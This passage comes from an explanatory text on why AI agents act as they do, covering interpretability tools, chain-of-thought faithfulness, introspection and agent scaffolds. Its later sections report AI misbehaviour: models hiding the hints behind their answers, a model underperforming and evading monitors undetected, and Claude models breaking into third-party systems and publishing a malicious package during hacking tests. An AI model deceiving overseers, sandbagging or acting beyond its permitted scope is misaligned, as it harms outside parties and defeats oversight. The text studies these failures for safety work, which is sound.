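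The features also change with the random seed. If researchers train two autoencoders on the same activations, often fewer than half of the features match. Common features with a clear meaning tend to appear in both, while rare ones vary a lot. The underspecification described in the previous section therefore affects the autoencoder as well as the model. This makes unusual actions particularly hard to explain, because the features behind them may well be rare. Barez and colleagues recommend treating the output of a sparse autoencoder as one valid approximate breakdown of the activations, not as the true list of features.

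A developer who knows what she is looking for can often do better with a probe, a simple classifier that she trains on labelled activations. If she has a thousand activations from dark rooms and a thousand from bright ones, she can find the direction that separates them. But she can't use a probe to discover something she hasn't thought of.

### Attribution graphs

A perfect list of features would still not explain an action, because the developer would also need to know how the features combined to produce it. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and described it in *Circuit Tracing*. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram showing which features influenced other features and the output for one input. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied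 the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model released in October 2024. In one example, they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model correctly answered "Austin".

**The replacement model.** Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a block of neurons, which processes the information at each token. The researchers train a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate what the blocks of neurons do. It takes in what goes into a block and predicts what comes out, using only a few active features at a time, and each feature can contribute to all later layers. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. Putting these features in place of the neurons gives a replacement model, which is easier to read but less accurate. On an 18-layer test model, the best replacement agreed with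 the original about the next token on 50% of prompts. (The researchers used only prompts that the original got right without being very confident.)

To study one prompt, the researchers correct the replacement model until it matches the original exactly on that prompt. If a neuron block's true output is 10 and the features add up to 8, they add an error term of 2. They also copy the original's attention patterns and hold them fixed. Even badly chosen features would match the original after these corrections, so the match is not evidence that the features are right.

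**The arrows.** With attention fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

influence of *s* on *t* = (activation of *s*) × (weight from *s* to *t*).

The total input to a feature is the sum of the values on its incoming arrows. Suppose a "Texas" feature receives 3 from features for Dallas, 1 from a feature for states and 0.5 from error terms, which nobody can interpret. Its total input is 4.5, and about 11% of that comes from the error terms.

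Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. The researchers remove those that contribute little to the output, which typically cuts the number of features by a factor of ten and lowers the explained share of behaviour by 20%. Hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows often remain. The researchers then group similar features by hand. For example, they combine three features for different uses of the word "digital" into one box. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no automatic method was good enough for all their cases.

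The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers change a group of features in the original model and see whether the effects match the graph's predictions. The Dallas graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, as well as a more direct path to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, it answered "Sacramento".

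Such checks sometimes give less clear results. Ameisen and colleagues tested a graph for the sum 36 + 59, in which some features represented the final digits of the two numbers. Suppressing the features for the 6 made the model answer 98, as if both final digits were 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should give an answer ending in 2, because 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. The researchers describe their interventions as generally consistent with the graphs, with some deviations.

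### A rhyme chosen in advance

In the best-known result of this method, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, about a man who "saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A language model produces one token at a time, so the researchers expected it to write most of the line and select a rhyme only at the end.

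Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line. These features influenced both the last word of the line and the words leading up to it. For example, the "rabbit" features promoted the word "like", which leads naturally to a comparison with an animal. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model worded the line to end in "habit" instead. The researchers call this planning, in the sense that a representation of a later word affects the words before it.

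The researchers also tried to change the word that ended a line of a poem. When they strengthened features for "green" at the line break before it, the model tended to end the line in "green", but the same change at any other token had no effect. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. In one poem, a line about a peaceful night became a line about a lone white rabbit.

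This is the kind of explanation of action selection that a developer needs. If we treat each word as an action, it shows what caused the model to choose "like" and what would have changed the choice, which nobody could have learned from the text alone. However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They can't say whether the model did no planning in the others or the replacement model lacked the right features.

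Lindsey and colleagues judged that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They acknowledge that the published cases are successes, and that even in these the graphs capture a small fraction of what the model was doing. The one-quarter figure is best read as a rough estimate, since it rests on the researchers' own judgement rather than a measurement, and they know the tool well and had good reason to want it to work.

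Later studies suggest that the result doesn't hold for language models in general. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where’s the Plan?*, looked for planned rhymes in three families of models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, at more than ten sizes. They could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break in all three families, and more clearly in larger models. But when they swapped activations between runs to test whether the models used this information to choose the rhyme, they found that only Gemma-3-27B did. A developer who had only used a probe to read the activations would have concluded that all the models planned ahead. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What’s the plan?*, describe the Claude result as qualitative and propose much simpler tests for this kind of planning, which they applied to rhymes and question answering.

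### Routes through a warehouse

Researchers have gone further with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the level impossible to finish. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to play by reinforcement learning, without programming any planning procedure into it. It solved more levels when they let it compute for extra steps before it moved, which suggested that it had learned to plan.

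Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the agent's plans in the network's activations. They trained simple probes to predict from the activations, for each square on the board, whether the agent would later push a box off that square and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed a route, which the researchers could follow as it developed over successive steps of computation. When they altered the activations to represent a different route, the agent acted differently. The network had learned a procedure resembling a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

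In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque and colleagues had also used probes to read and change an agent's future moves. They explained that the agent sometimes walked in circles before tackling a difficult level because each extra move gave the network another round of computation, and so more time to complete its plan. An observer might have mistaken this for confusion. Some of the same researchers later traced parts of the search to particular weights.

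People can therefore partly read the choices of some trained agents, but this one was a favourable case. The network had only about 1.3 million parameters, and its activations kept the layout of the board, so the researchers knew where to look for information about each square. They also knew what a plan in Sokoban consists of. When an agent built on a language model repairs a company's software, nobody has mapped out the possible plans, and the agent's activations aren't laid out like the software.

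### Several explanations of one network

Even if a graph or a set of probes fits a developer's network well, another explanation might fit just as well. Méloux and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They trained the networks on simple logical functions such as XOR, which a network can compute in more than one way. It could check that at least one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it could check separately for "A without B" and "B without A", and output 1 if it finds either.

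Méloux and colleagues found that the usual standards of evidence often didn't single out one explanation. Different parts of the same network could each reproduce its behaviour on their own, and the same part could have several interpretations. The researchers also took possible algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched each step, including when they intervened on the network. Several algorithms matched the same network, and a single algorithm could match in more than one place.

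Attribution graphs can mislead in a similar way. The report *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, posted on the online forum LessWrong, studied a toy model whose workings the researchers already knew. It found that a cross-layer transcoder could match the model's behaviour while misdescribing the steps that produced it. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps, and the penalty on active features could encourage this. In the Dallas example, a graph with this fault would have an arrow straight from Dallas to Austin and leave out Texas. Swapping in the California features is good evidence that the Texas step is real, but researchers test few arrows in a typical graph this way. The report also has preliminary evidence from real language models, where transcoders that work on one layer at a time sometimes implied a very different mechanism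 from cross-layer ones for the same behaviour.

Méloux and colleagues raise the possibility that an explanation does not have to be unique if people can use it to predict and control the network. This seems right for many practical purposes. A developer can use either of two explanations to repair the network if the two agree about every change she might make. If they disagree about something she cares about, she can test that case, as Zhong and colleagues did with the Clock and Pizza algorithms.

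The reply works less well for large models, because the developer has to know which rival explanations to test. Méloux and colleagues could list them all for a tiny network, but nobody can do so for a language model. She might test her explanation thoroughly against one rival and never think of another that predicts different behavior in a situation her agent will encounter next month.

### Influence without the function

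An attribution graph shows the strength of each influence on one prompt, but not necessarily the function that the network computes. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) write in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that "explanations of attribution graphs are not explanations of computational graphs". They object that transcoders approximate a network with simpler functions of a different form, which makes it hard to relate the explanation to the weights that perform the computation. This also makes it hard to predict what the network will do with inputs unlike those people have studied.

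Two imaginary cleaning robots illustrate the problem. Both have a "dirty floor" feature that promotes a "keep cleaning" feature by way of an attention head. In one robot, the head always passes the signal on. In the other, it passes the signal on in proportion to the brightness of the room:

- first robot: keep cleaning = dirt
- second robot: keep cleaning = dirt × brightness

When dirt and brightness are both 1, the two robots' attribution graphs are identical, with a single arrow of strength 1 from "dirty floor" to "keep cleaning". The second robot's graph has no arrow from brightness because brightness acts by changing where the head attends, and the method holds attention fixed. If someone closes the curtains and brightness falls to 0, only the first robot keeps cleaning.

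Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs show what information moves from one token to another, but not why the model moved it. Lindsey and colleagues found an example when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small". The features for opposites seemed to have an important part of their effect by changing attention, which the graph could not show.

An attribution graph is meant to explain a single output, so a developer who wants to know about dark rooms should make a graph for a dark room. That graph would expose the difference between the two robots, but she would know to make it only if she already suspected that brightness mattered. Ameisen and colleagues also tried to find connections that hold across all prompts by looking directly at the weights between features. Many of the strongest connections were meaningless because they joined features that are never active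 together. The researchers could filter out most of these using statistics on which features occur together, but this also changed which of the remaining connections looked important.

Bushnaq and colleagues propose breaking up the weights instead of the activations. They write each table of weights as a sum of simple pieces, each of which responds to one direction in its input and produces one direction in its output. They train the pieces so that only a few are necessary for any one input. In the two-weight robot from the previous section, the weight on the battery would be unnecessary whenever the battery was full, because the network would multiply it by zero. To check that the other pieces are unnecessary, a program removes them in many combinations, including those likely to change the output most, and the output should stay nearly the same.

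They applied this to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The pieces were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features and were less prone to splitting. The method also covered attention, where a single piece often spanned several heads. The researchers used these findings to rewrite by hand the part of the model involved in predicting emotions, and the model changed as they intended. Predictable edits to the weights are stronger evidence of understanding than a plausible diagram. But the model is tiny by current standards, the researchers evaluated their own method, and they say that understanding how networks use their weights will take more work.

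### How far the tools have come

In their survey, Barez and colleagues regard the main assumptions behind these methods, including superposition and the idea that features are directions, as useful approximations that hold in some settings and fail in others. Any tool that relies on these assumptions has the same limits. Most of the evidence on how well cross-layer transcoders match a model comes from small models and short passages like those in the transcoder's training data. Few other teams have used them, partly because they take so much computation to train. Training a set for a model with nine billion parameters took nearly 4,000 hours of computation on H100s, a type of high-end AI chip. Because models that learn similar tasks may represent them differently, even a complete account of one model might not apply to its successor.

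Barez and colleagues also report a more direct test of whether looking inside a model helps. Researchers had AI agents predict how a model would have behaved in different circumstances. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that had only the transcript of what it had written.

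## Whether a system's own account of its reasons can be trusted

Agents built on language models write a great deal about their own reasons, and reading this text takes far less work than interpreting their activations. A developer who wants to know why an agent acted could start with its own account, if she had grounds to believe it.

Suppose an agent deletes a folder of old logs from a company's server. Before acting, it writes that the disk is nearly full and that nobody has opened the logs for a year. This is its chain of thought, the text in which a language model reasons before it answers or acts, and it can affect the action because it becomes part of the model's input. The next day, the developer asks why the agent deleted the logs, and it answers that it needed to free up space. This explanation came too late to affect the deletion, and the model may have produced it by rereading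 the transcript, as anyone else could. The developer then asks how sure the agent was that nobody needed the logs. Its answer is a report on an internal state, and the transcript may contain nothing to check it against.

### Plausible accounts and faithful ones

An account is faithful to the degree that its stated reasons match the process that produced the action. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) uses a similar definition. An account is plausible if people find it convincing, which they can judge without knowing anything about the process.

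A system's explanation of its behavior can be convincing but wrong. For example, the developer of the cleaning robot that leaves whenever the room gets dark could connect a language model to it and ask why it drove to the charger. If it answered "My battery was running low," almost anyone would believe it. The battery was low on all 500 simulated evenings, but that had no effect on what the robot did.

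Barez and colleagues give several reasons to expect language models to produce convincing explanations that don't reflect how they reached their answers. Training rewards fluent, knowledgeable text, and the training data contain many examples of people explaining themselves. A model can learn from these what a good explanation looks like without learning anything about its own calculations. Later training for helpfulness may further favour convincing explanations. A model that has memorised an answer can still write out a derivation of it.

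### Planting a hint

A developer usually can't check a system's account of its reasons against the process behind its decision, because that process is what she is trying to find out. Researchers get round this by adding a cause they control. Turpin and colleagues published the best-known early experiment of this kind in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how they added cues to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them.

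Young's own experiment has four steps:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer and its chain of thought.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the answer changes to C, count the hint as having influenced it.
4. For those answers only, check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

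The faithfulness rate is then

(influenced answers whose chain of thought acknowledges the hint) ÷ (all influenced answers).

If the hint changes 30 answers out of 100 and the text acknowledges it in 12 of those 30, the rate is 40%. The other 70 answers don't count.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) puts the same study's rates below 20%, presumably because it counts different cases. Chen and colleagues also found that when reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often to earn rewards, their chains of thought still mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

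Young tested 12 newer and older reasoning models from nine families on 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the chain of thought acknowledged them in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little relation to model size. These rates are much higher than those from 2025, but they don't show that models have become more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier rate. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since 2025, and the new standard for acknowledging a hint was broader.

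The rates also depend heavily on how the reasoning is checked. Young used two methods. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a program searched for telltale phrases, and a panel of three other models judged the texts without any.

| What the hint consisted of | Rate according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Rate according to phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
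| A claim that the model had given this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer that an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer from unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The hint that gives a professor's opinion has the highest acknowledgement rate by phrase search and the second lowest by the judge. A chain of thought might mention the professor but then present the answer as worked out independently. The phrase search would count that as an acknowledgement, but a judge checking whether the answer depended on the hint might not.

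Whether a model acknowledges a hint may also depend on what the hint suggests. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. A developer who had tested only harmful hints would have thought the model almost always acknowledged them, whatever they suggested.

Someone who sees only the final answer learns even less. In a rougher keyword comparison, Young found that about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young thinks the models systematically suppress mention of the hint, although final answers are usually short and would leave out most of the reasoning anyway. Brevity doesn't explain some cases in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026),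 where models wrote that they could see no hints in the question while the hints were changing their answers.

### Whether an incomplete account is unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava object that the hint experiment measures the wrong thing. A model's calculations are spread over an enormous number of units, so any account in ordinary sentences has to leave out most of the detail. In their view, a chain of thought that omits the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful.

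They first repeated the experiment on three small models, and at least 80% of the chains of thought failed. They then ran other tests on the failures. In one, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the text had been contributing to it. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. They also found that a hint could change what the model wrote, and through that its answer, even when the text never mentioned the hint.

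Finally, the models answered each question many times. The chance that at least one of 16 chains of thought would mention the professor's hint was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. The models hardly ever mentioned hints hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, however many times they answered.

The 90% figure can hold even if any single chain of thought is unlikely to mention the hint. If each one mentions it independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁶, which reaches 90% when *p* is only about 13%. An agent normally writes one chain of thought before it acts, so a developer reading it would probably find no mention of the hint.

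A system's account of its reasons can leave something out and still be accurate in every sentence. But a developer needs to know what would have changed the action, and in these experiments the action depended on the hint. An account that omits the hint could therefore lead her to fix the wrong thing.

### Carrying the one

Sometimes a model's account describes a process that doesn't seem to have taken place. When Lindsey and colleagues made an attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to 36 + 59, they found two sets of features working in parallel. One set estimated the sum at about 92. The other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

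The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but the graph contained no sign of it. The reply adds a step and leaves out the estimate, so it isn't a shortened version of what happened.

Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Training adjusted its weights until its sums were correct, while its explanations imitate those that people write. Other models may add in ways even less like the method taught in school. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and proposed that they add with a version of the Clock algorithm.

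The case covers only one small calculation, and an attribution graph captures only part of what a model does. The model also gave its answer straight away. If asked to write out its working first, it might have carried the 1 in the text and used the result.

### How people explain their own choices

People make similar mistakes. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position when explaining their choice, and virtually all of them denied that it could have had an effect when the researchers asked directly.

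Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices using common beliefs about what causes such choices. Observers who hear only a description of the situation tend to give the same explanations, which suggests that the person who chose had no special access to the cause. Claude's account of addition fits this pattern, since anyone who learned addition in school could have given the same account.

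The psychologists Ericsson and Simon argued in 1980 that people can accurately report what they are thinking while they work on a problem, even if their later explanations are unreliable. If something similar holds for language models, developers should trust a chain of thought more than an explanation requested afterwards. But people and models can make similar errors for different reasons, so experiments on people can't settle whether it does.

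### Reasoning that has to be in the text

A better argument for trusting the chain of thought, at least on hard tasks, is that the text is part of the calculation. A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can calculate before it produces the next token. If a problem needs more steps than the layers allow, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back.

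Researchers can test whether a model relies on its written reasoning by changing the text. For example, a model that relies on its written steps to multiply two long numbers should get the wrong answer if someone alters one of the intermediate products. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) describes earlier experiments of this kind, which used task difficulty and altered steps to find out when a model needed its chain of thought. It warns that passing such a test doesn't show that the text contains everything relevant. On easier problems, the text may have very little effect on the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) mentions models that settle on an answer early and then keep producing reasoning that doesn't affect it.

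For safety, developers care most about whether someone reading an agent's chain of thought could catch harmful behaviour. Researchers call this monitorability. It is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, since the agent could misstate why it wanted a password and still reveal that it was about to steal one.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released that September, reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded monitoring during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden messages in innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk "may largely be bounded to lower reasoning tasks".

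This roughly fits the argument, because a model can hide only the reasoning it doesn't need to write down. Most of the findings also come from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they are better evidence of what it can do than of what it normally does. But dangerous actions don't always take much reasoning, since an agent can delete a folder with one short command.

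Models may also become able to do more reasoning without writing it down. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which send information through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token, so the model can do more calculation between one written word and the next. The experts Fortune interviewed didn't necessarily think this had made Astra itself harder to monitor, but they feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read any of the steps.

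### Reports on internal states

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for counting a model's report on its internal state as introspection. First, the report must be accurate. Second, it must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. A model that calls itself a transformer is accurate, but it may only be repeating its training data. Third, the report can't come from the model reading its own earlier output. Fourth, the model must have registered the state before putting it into words. If someone stimulated units that promote the word "love", a model might complete the sentence "I am thinking about" with "love" without having recognised anything.

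To test this, Lindsey added patterns to the activations of several Claude models. For one pattern, he recorded a model's activations on text in capital letters and subtracted its activations on ordinary text. He then added the resulting pattern for capitals during a conversation and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 said it did and connected the thought with loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the answer. Opus 4 and 4.1 performed best, detecting injected thoughts about 20% of the time when he chose the right layer and strength. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and adds that other details in the replies, such as a description of the thought as overly intense, may be made up. He also acknowledges that he didn't directly demonstrate the last of his four conditions.

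Tests of whether a model can detect an injection need control trials, in which researchers inject nothing, because otherwise a model that always claimed to detect something would look successful. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the researchers therefore tell the model in the prompt that half the trials are controls. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that when researchers simply asked the model whether it detected an injection, the injection raised the probability of a "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The model's intermediate layers showed stronger signs of detection, so the information was present but hardly affected the reply.

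Another of Lindsey's experiments is more worrying for a developer who wants to ask an agent whether it meant to do something. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into a model's reply and then asked the model whether it had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. But when he also injected a pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the reply, the model said the word was intentional. It had not chosen the word in either case, so its second answer was wrong about where the word came from, even though the answer depended on a real internal state.

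In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which internal states a model can put into words. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they looked for the pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. They averaged over a thousand prompts so that each pattern would reflect what the model could talk about in general, rather than what it was writing at the time.

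Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered "Soccer", the pattern for that word was strongly active. When they replaced it with the pattern for "Rugby", the model named rugby. They then split the representation of each concept into a part made up of these word patterns and a remainder. The word patterns accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in the representation, but swapping them moved the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5%.

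A model can therefore report on some of its internal states, but these make up a small part of its activity, and the rest can also affect what it does. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude answered "French" when asked to name the language, but wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Its report and its writing drew on different information, so the report was a poor guide to what it would write.

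These word patterns also included silent steps like the one from Dallas to Texas. When Claude had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. Anthropic ran these tests on its own models. The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues consider it approximate and incomplete.

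### Checking a self-report

Barez and colleagues treat self-reports as weak evidence that needs independent support, and they recommend four checks. Developers can change the cause the agent named and see whether its action changes. They can compare the report with what other methods find inside the model. They can ask the same question several times or in different words and see whether the answers agree. They can also test whether the model is right more often when it expresses more confidence.

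The most informative way to check the account of the agent that deleted the logs is to change the cause it gave. Its developer can restore the server in a test environment, make the disk half empty, and run the agent again. If it still deletes the logs, lack of space wasn't necessary for the deletion. She should run the test many times with the original disk and with the half-empty one, because the model samples its text at random.

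Barez and colleagues note that rephrasing a question can produce contradictory explanations, which would show that at least one of them is wrong. Agreement between repeated explanations is much weaker evidence that they are right. A model that had learned the school method of addition from its training data could describe carrying the 1 every time, even if it added the numbers another way.

Training can improve self-reports. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained to disclose hidden objectives did so with high accuracy, but researchers can measure that accuracy only if they already know the objective. Barez and colleagues conclude that self-reports alone can't establish that a model has no hidden objective. If an agent denies having one, its developer can't test the denial by changing a cause the agent named, because the agent hasn't named any.

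## How instructions, tools, memory and chance shape a single agent's choices

The developer whose agent deleted the old logs can rerun it with a half-empty disk because she controls what the agent receives. But the state of the disk is only one possible cause of the deletion. The agent's instructions, stored notes and tools can also change what it does, and two runs can differ even if all of these are the same.

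### One cycle of an agent

In the case of the deleted logs, the last cycles of the agent's loop might have gone like this:

1. The scaffold puts the standing instructions at the top of the model's input. They tell the agent to keep the disk less than 90% full.
2. The scaffold searches a store of notes from earlier runs and adds one that seems relevant: "The team is happy for old logs to go."
3. The model writes out some reasoning. The disk is 96% full, so it should find out which files are old.
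4. The model writes a command that lists when someone last opened each file, and the scaffold runs it.
5. The scaffold adds the result to the model's input. Nobody has opened the logs for a year.
6. The cycle starts again with this longer input, and the model writes the command that deletes the folder.

Any of these could be a cause of the deletion, in the sense that changing it would have saved the logs. The agent might have left them alone if the limit had been 98% or the note had been missing, and it might have moved them to cheaper storage if it had a tool for that. The tool that lists files could also have contributed. If the list doesn't include reads by other programs, logs that an auditing program reads every night will look abandoned.

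The parts also change each other's effects. Suppose the developer adds an instruction to get approval before deleting anything. On a new server with no stored notes, the agent asks for approval every time she tests it. On the original server, the agent finds the note about old logs, treats it as approval, and deletes them. As with the delivery robot's two updates, she can't say how much the instruction contributes without specifying what else is present.

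Sculley and colleagues at Google named this problem "Changing Anything Changes Everything" in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). They were writing about models that developers retrain, where adding or removing one input can change the weights on all the others. The log agent's weights stay fixed, but the model processes the instruction, the note and the list of files together, so the effect of each still depends on the others.

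### How the parts combined in real incidents

In 2026, Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' computers during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes the first three. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Their instructions set no limits on where they could look.

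In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that also covered the fourth incident and shows how other parts of the cycle contributed. During the exercise, Claude Mythos 5 found a document about a Python package that someone at the fictional target company would regularly install. Nobody had registered that name on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The model uploaded a malicious package under the name, and 15 outside systems installed it.

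In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the tool command for doing so didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, and also broke into a third party's system.

Memory also had an effect. When a run gets too long for the model's input, the scaffold replaces the older history with a shorter version, in a step called compaction. The researchers paused the record of the Mythos 5 run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model almost never acknowledged this possibility shortly before the second compaction, but did so in about 40% of its answers shortly afterwards.

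The effect of the same instruction also depended on how far before the action it appeared. At various points before a harmful action by Mythos 5, the researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope.

| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Reruns in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

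A developer who tested the reminder only at the last moment would have thought it nearly always worked, but after the model had taken three more turns, the reminder failed more than half the time.

### Why identical runs differ

An agent given the same input twice may act differently the second time. The most obvious reason is sampling, which a developer can remove by setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the highest-scoring token. In theory, the same input should then always produce the same text.

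In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines tested this by giving an open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

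The differences begin with rounding. Computers store only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and does so again after adding the second 4. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010. In a language model, such differences are usually too small to matter, but they can change which token is chosen when two have nearly equal scores. That token then becomes part of the input for everything the model generates afterward.

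Thinking Machines found that, when a language model generates text, the order of the additions changes with the number of requests the server processes together. Servers handle requests from several users in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up the additions. An agent's action can therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at that moment, which wouldn't normally appear in the agent's own log. If a server processes exactly the same set of requests again, it gets exactly the same results, so the changing order doesn't come from the chip doing many calculations at once and adding up the results in whatever order they finish, as is commonly thought.

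When the researchers made the order of additions independent of the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the improved version of their method took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. Developers who run the model themselves can therefore remove this source of variation, with some loss of speed. A firm that rents access to another company's model may not have that option.

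Small differences add up over a long run. Suppose each step has a probability of 0.99 of repeating exactly, given that all the earlier steps have done so. The probability that a run of 100 steps repeats exactly is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

The Mythos 5 run had 1,881 actions. Even if each action had a 99.9% chance of repeating, the whole run would repeat only about 15% of the time. These figures apply only to exact repetition, since a rerun that departs from the original at step 40 may still reach the same result. But if the developer reruns her log agent once from the beginning and it leaves the logs alone, she can't tell whether her change prevented the damage or the agent happened to take a different path.

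### Rerunning from a chosen point

She can get a clearer answer by starting later. She keeps the record up to just before the deletion, changes one thing in it, and lets the agent continue from there many times. She does the same with the unchanged record and compares the results:

effect of the change = P(action | changed history) − P(action | original history).

If the agent deletes the logs in 90 of 100 reruns with the original, full disk and in 20 of 100 with a half-empty one, the change reduced the probability of deletion by 70 percentage points. The full disk was an important cause, but something else can also lead to deletion.

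Anthropic used this method on the incident in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. The model's reasoning had described the company's website as real. The researchers added different pieces of information to the record and measured how often the model then interacted with the site.

| What the researchers added | Any interaction | Changing data, scanning or trying to bypass a login |
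|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% | 17% |
| A banner on the site forbidding access | 23% | 2% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

Evidence that the model lacked permission made a large difference, while further evidence that the company was real made little. A developer can learn from this what would have prevented the attack. She could not have found that out just by reading that the model knew the site was real.

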